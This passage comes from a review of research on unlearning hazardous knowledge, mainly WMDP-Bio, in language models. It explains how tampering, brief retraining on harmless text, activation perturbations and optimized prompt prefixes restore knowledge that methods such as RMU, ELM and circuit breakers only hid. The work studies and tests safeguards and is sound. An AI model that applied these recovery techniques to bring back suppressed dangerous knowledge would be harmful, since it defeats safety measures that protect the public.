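| RepNoise | 29 | 65 | 0.88 | 59 | 7.1 | 0.78 |
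| RMU with LAT | 32 | 64 | 0.84 | 60 | 7.1 | 0.73 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 67 | 0.93 | 52 | 1.3 | 0.17 |
| TAR | 28 | 36 | 0.19 | 54 | 1.2 | 0.09 |

The unlearning score compares the loss on the forget topic with the loss of general ability, before any tampering:

unlearning score = (drop in WMDP-Bio − drop in utility) / (original WMDP-Bio − 0.25)

All quantities run from 0 to 1. Utility is a weighted average in which MT-Bench counts for half, and MMLU and AGIEval, another set of exam questions, count for a quarter each. A model that performed at chance on WMDP-Bio with no other loss would score 1.

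Rerouting and ELM have the best unlearning scores and write almost as fluently as the original model, yet tampering restored 91% of the lost accuracy for rerouting and all of it for ELM. A high score before tampering evidently doesn't show that the forgetting will last. Among the fluent models, RMU regained the least, 70%. That probably understates how much knowledge it still had, since retraining another RMU version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on arithmetic problems restored 92%.

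TAR looks like the exception, because no tampering test raised it above 36%. Che and colleagues nevertheless call its resistance "unremarkable", because the model could barely write. Its utility fell from about 0.65 to 0.27, which almost cancelled its drop on WMDP-Bio:

(0.42 − 0.38) / 0.45 ≈ 0.09

A model this damaged has lost far more than dangerous biology. But poor fluency can't fully explain why TAR resisted tampering, because the gradient difference model wrote just as badly and tampering restored 93% of its lost accuracy. TAR's resistance more likely comes from its training, which simulates brief retraining and adjusts the weights until the retraining fails. That also makes brief retraining a poor test of TAR. If the knowledge doesn't come back, it may be gone, or the training may only have made it slow to return.

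### Harmless biology, dangerous biology and Wikipedia

Che and colleagues retrained the models on three kinds of text: dangerous biology papers from the forget set, harmless biology papers, and WikiText. The forget-set papers could have taught the models the material again, so the result from the harmless papers is the most informative. A single weight update on 64 excerpts from the harmless papers raised WMDP-Bio accuracy by more than 25 points in six of the eight models, or roughly 300 more correct answers per model.

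Across 65 models saved at various stages of unlearning, retraining on WikiText tended to work on the same models as pruning and some of the prompt-based tests, while retraining on biology text had a pattern of success unlike any of the others. The learned activation vectors also tended to work best on the models that were vulnerable to prompts. The paper says that all retraining took at most 16 steps, but its appendix lists runs of up to 50, which is still very little training.

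Prompts alone recovered much less. The best of the five prompt-based tests reached 28% for rerouting, 34% for RMU and 38% for ELM. Jang and colleagues had recovered much more from an ELM version of the same model with their irrelevant text, so a working prompt may exist even when a search fails to find one. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) found that prompting recovered less from RMU than from ELM or NPO, and that all three methods damaged harmless knowledge close to the forget set. Since direction removal and retraining do restore RMU models, RMU seems to resist prompts because it blocks the knowledge more thoroughly, not because it erases more of it.

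A few dozen excerpts of harmless biology don't contain the answers to over a thousand specialist questions, so researchers usually infer that the answers were already in the weights and retraining only made them accessible again.

Brief retraining can show that knowledge was hidden rather than removed only if a model that had never learned the answers would gain much less from the same retraining. Che and colleagues partially checked this. Tampering raised the original model's score only from 70% to 71%, so tampering doesn't substantially raise every model's score. But the original model could already answer most of the questions, so it had less to gain than a model that had never learned the answers.

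### Can retraining teach the test?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that retraining can raise the score even of a model that never knew the answers. They turned TOFU, the benchmark about fictitious authors, into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each of 200 authors. They tested Phi-1.5, a small model that could not have known the answers because it was released before TOFU existed. Training it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions significantly raised its accuracy on others.

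Feng and colleagues conclude that retraining on one part of a benchmark about invented authors may give the model knowledge about another part. "Knowledge" may be too strong a word. If they split the data by question rather than by author, some test questions were about authors the model had just read about. If they split it by author, the model probably learned to guess from patterns left by the language model that invented the 200 authors and wrote the wrong answers. Either way, a higher score after retraining doesn't prove that the model had the facts beforehand.

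A second experiment tested whether the form of the retraining text affects recovery. It used an NPO model whose unlearning text was multiple-choice questions and an RMU model whose unlearning text was papers. Each was retrained on harmless questions and, separately, on harmless papers. Recovery generally took fewer examples when the retraining text had the same form as the unlearning text. Someone who doesn't know which form the developer used could therefore underestimate how much knowledge is left in the model.

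The third experiment poses the biggest problem for earlier studies. Feng and colleagues scored the same retrained models in two ways. One method, also used by Łucki and colleagues, takes the answer letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. The other leaves out the letters and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the words of each answer, averaged over their length. Retraining brought the models back to about their original accuracy when they were scored by letter, but not when they were scored by wording, particularly for NPO.

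The letter scores may still be valid, since a model that reliably picks the right letter must be getting the answer from somewhere. NPO training had also made the wording of correct answers less likely, and a few examples of harmless text may not reverse that. The model could therefore recognize an answer and still give its wording a low probability. The result does show that a model can recover in one format but not another, so a study that reports only letter scores has measured recognition, not the ability to produce an answer.

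Feng and colleagues also argue that an optimized prompt can itself supply information. Łucki and colleagues had used a computer-generated prefix of 100 tokens to raise their RMU model's score on WMDP-Bio to nearly 55%. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a prefix can hold about 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits. Encoding the answers to 55% of 1,300 four-choice questions takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits, so the prefix could hold them.

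Although the prefix has room for the answers, it probably doesn't contain most of them, because the researchers optimized it on fewer than ten questions. Feng and colleagues' own experiment is better evidence. They trained a small Llama model on the test answers, used that model and seven questions to produce a prefix, and gave the prefix to the original model, which had not been trained on the answers. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. With only seven questions, the prefix more likely encouraged good guessing than passed on facts. Guessing can raise scores on WMDP-Bio, where O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option scores 46%.

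Feng and colleagues also searched for the shortest prompt that would make a model give the right answer. Success rates for the original, RMU and NPO models differed little when the model only had to rank the correct letter above the other three. But when it had to write the answer out, the RMU model did worse than the original on biology, while the NPO model tended to do better than the original.

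They propose that a test should add as little information to the model as possible and cover the ways people will use the model. They want researchers to state and limit how much information a test could add, and to report results for several answer formats side by side. They also recommend tests of memorization as a strict standard. If a model can still reproduce a training text from a much shorter prompt, unlearning has failed, but if it can't, unlearning may or may not have succeeded.

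### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had already designed an experiment that meets part of this objection. They start from a definition. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 instead, and a developer trained a model on that history and then unlearned the date. If unlearning really removes the date, the resulting weights should not depend on which year was correct. In symbols, with Y for the answer, θ for the trained weights and U for the unlearning procedure,

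I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information.

Nobody can compute this for a large model, so researchers estimate it. They choose facts where knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others, and unlearn them all. Then they retrain the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. Retraining can undo a general tendency to suppress such facts, but it can't teach the model the ones in the test. They unlearn from plain text but retrain and test with multiple-choice questions, so that a model can't appear to have lost the facts just by avoiding one format.

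They used four sets of facts, each with 785 questions:

- the years of major events in the 20th century
- MMLU questions, grouped so that the groups share little information
- WMDP questions, filtered to remove overlaps
- random birth years for randomly generated names, which the model first had to learn

On Llama 3 8B they tested gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers, set just strong enough to cost at most 5% of the accuracy on other material. They measured

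recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining / original model's accuracy after the same retraining

For the three sets of facts from the model's original training, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. Correct guesses count toward this rate, so it differs from the recovered gap. If the original model scored 80%, a model that only guessed would have a recovery rate of 25/80, or 31%. An unlearned model that rose from 30% to 70.4% would have a recovery rate of 88% but a recovered gap of 0.81, which is still most of what it had seemed to lose.

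Stronger unlearning made little difference. In one series of RMU models made to unlearn the historical dates, retraining restored the dates even after accuracy on other material had fallen to 25%. Deeb and Roger also recovered most of the lost accuracy from the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released. They had to try many more settings with a RepNoise model, which is designed to resist retraining, but they reached the same accuracy as they did by retraining the original model.

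The random birth years provide the control that Feng and colleagues ask for. Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen any of these years, and its best accuracy on the held-out fifth was 31.2%. That is slightly above chance, as expected for the best of many runs on a few hundred questions. A random year gives the model almost nothing to guess from, unlike the wording of invented biographies.

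The other sets have no such control. WMDP provides the weakest evidence of them, because retraining on hundreds of its questions could teach a model to pick long answers even if it lacks the knowledge. Every option in the historical dates set is a year, so picking long answers wouldn't help there. Recovery was nearly complete on the dates too, which makes them the most convincing of the three sets.

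On the birth years, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on incorrect answers unexpectedly stayed below 35%, close to chance. So the test doesn't come out positive for every model. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a short extra round of training are stored more superficially in the weights and are easier to reverse. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which first teach the model invented facts, make some unlearning methods look more thorough than they would be on knowledge from the original training. However, Deeb and Roger tried only one set of facts taught this way.

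They also checked whether the test can find knowledge that is certainly there. They taught a model the birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of those years by changing only the second half. Unlearning therefore didn't change the weights trained on the years. Accuracy on the unlearned years fell to 35%, while accuracy on the other birth years was still 82%. Retraining on other years quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned ones to 83%.

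If retraining doesn't recover the facts, they may still be hidden in the model. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a method could hide each fact separately, for example in different layers, so that uncovering some wouldn't uncover the rest. Their design also requires separate facts, so it can't test whether a model has lost a skill such as programming, because practising one part of a skill improves the others.

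### A title the model never read again

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, had models write answers instead of choosing multiple-choice letters. They used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5 forget ten TOFU authors. For each author, they picked one book and removed every passage that mentioned it from the retraining text. After retraining the model on the remaining text, they checked whether it would name the missing book.

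In one case, the original model completed a list of an author's works with "Le Petit Sultan". The unlearned model gave "Tensor Law", and the retrained model gave "Le Petit Sultan" again, although the retraining text mentioned only a different book by the same author. Neither guessing nor a trick with answer letters could produce that title. A similar experiment with Harry Potter recovered the name Hermione Granger using text that contained neither word.

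In both experiments, retraining recovered the missing words more than 70% of the time when unlearning had been brief, and it recovered less after longer unlearning. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that gradient ascent is reversible only when it is mild. On TOFU, success fell after about 40 steps of retraining, perhaps because the model had begun to overfit to the retraining text.

Hu and colleagues then used WMDP and Zephyr-7B. They chose 15 questions, found public articles on related subjects, and had GPT write paragraphs of general background that did not directly answer any test question. After retraining on these paragraphs, the models wrote answers to 70 questions without seeing the multiple-choice options, and another language model graded the answers.

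| Method | Unlearned | Retrained | Recovered gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.20 | 0.83 |
| Gradient difference | 1.09 | 5.20 | 0.85 |
| NPO | 1.00 | 5.08 | 0.83 |

The original model scored 5.92. These scores show that retraining restores more than multiple-choice performance, but part of the gain may be fluency rather than dangerous knowledge, because the unlearned models often wrote gibberish and the grader rewarded relevant answers. A fluent model that had never studied the subject would also score above 1. The missing book titles are fewer and less important, but they are cleaner evidence.

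### How a model relearns when it never knew

All these studies would be easier to interpret alongside a model that had never been trained on the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on all the data and the others on data from which they had filtered out documents about dangerous biology. The strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

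For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breakers to the model trained on all the data, using LoRA adapters on six layers from layer 5 to layer 30. They also made a version that combined circuit breakers with latent adversarial training.

Because guessing can raise a model's score on WMDP-Bio, they used two stricter versions of it. One keeps only the 868 questions left after removing those that three other language models could all answer from the options alone. The other measures the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing the options together, much like Feng and colleagues' scoring by wording.

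Retraining on WikiText quickly disabled the circuit breakers and raised the circuit-broken model's biology scores, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores. If the Wikipedia articles had taught the answers or a way of guessing them, the filtered models would have improved too, so the circuit-broken model must have had the knowledge all along. This is very nearly the comparison that the definition of removal requires, and it is the strongest evidence so far that circuit breakers hide knowledge.

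The filtered models also resisted being taught the material directly. O'Brien and colleagues retrained them on the WMDP forget set for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, and filtering held up more than ten times as long as existing safeguards added after training. Che and colleagues restored most of their models within 50 steps. The gap is large, though the two studies used different base models, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

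The filtered models are an imperfect stand-in for removal. The researchers deliberately filtered too much rather than too little, so the models probably lack more biology than a model that had missed only the forget set, which could slow their relearning. Even the unfiltered model answered only about half of WMDP-Bio correctly, and a stronger model might learn new facts faster.

Two results in the same study support Feng and colleagues' objection. Learned perturbations of the activations worked surprisingly well on the filtered models with multiple-choice questions, but not when the models saw no options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the perturbations brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. They also trained the filtered models on biology documents that a language model had rewritten to be false, expecting scores to fall, but scores often rose. False documents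 can hardly teach correct facts, so a rise on WMDP-Bio can evidently come from familiarity with the subject and its vocabulary alone. This is a good reason to discount small recoveries in studies without a never-trained model, but it would hardly account for a return from chance to 66%.

Another experiment shows how filtering and circuit breakers differ inside the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions and put a passage containing the answer before each one. Models that had only been filtered did well because they could use the passage. They lacked the facts but could still process the topic. Models with circuit breakers, including filtered ones, often failed even with the answer in front of them, so a circuit-broken model can fail a question for reasons unrelated to what it has stored. Combining retraining with such passages defeated every defence they tested.

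### Knowledge left in the token embeddings

If RMU leaves knowledge in the weights, some of it may be in weights that RMU doesn't change. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) examines the embedding matrix, which supplies the starting vector for each token. RMU trains only MLPs in a few layers, so a token such as "Hogwarts" enters the model with the same vector as before.

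Their method, EMBER, writes each token's vector e as a sum of shared features, plus a small error:

e = Y₁z₁ + Y₂z₂ + … + Yₖzₖ + error

The vectors zᵢ are directions that small groups of tokens share, and Yᵢ is how much of zᵢ this token contains. EMBER finds the features that belong mainly to the unwanted topic and subtracts them from the tokens associated with that topic. It changed at most 174 tokens per topic in Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.14% of the vocabulary.

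The researchers erased 18 topics, such as Harry Potter and the Second World War, with RMU alone and with RMU plus EMBER. They then retrained each model on a few paragraphs about the erased topic. The table gives average accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these topics.

| Model and method | Original | Erased | Retrained | Recovered gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 84.4 | 22.8 | 70 | 0.77 |
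| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU and EMBER | 84.4 | 22.2 | 47 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-2-2B, RMU | 73.3 | 43.4 | 56 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-2-2B, RMU and EMBER | 73.3 | 29.9 | 47 | 0.39 |

On Llama, both erased models started from the same accuracy, and editing the embeddings roughly halved what retraining restored. On Gemma, accuracy after retraining also fell, from 56% to 47%, but mainly because EMBER had made the initial erasure stronger. Retraining restored nearly the same share with or without it. The evidence that embeddings help RMU models relearn therefore comes largely from Llama.

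The embeddings seem more likely to help the model recognize the topic, so that later layers can look up the facts, than to hold the facts themselves. Suslik and colleagues describe them as an overlooked store of knowledge, but a few dozen vectors seem unlikely to contain everything a model knows about the Second World War. If the embeddings only provide cues to the topic, RMU would leave those cues intact, and retraining could use them to restore access to the facts. EMBER would remove the cues. The facts might still be in the later layers, but the model would have less to lead it to them.

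The controls don't settle this. Replacing the same tokens' vectors with an average vector, or adding noise to them, erased much less than EMBER did. On Llama, accuracy stayed at 69.6% and 76.9%, compared with 45.8% for EMBER alone. This shows that the particular features matter for erasure. But the researchers did not report how models with these cruder edits relearn, so other damage to the same tokens might slow relearning too. They also retrained on text about the erased topic and had no model that had never read about it for comparison, so some of the 47% could be new learning.
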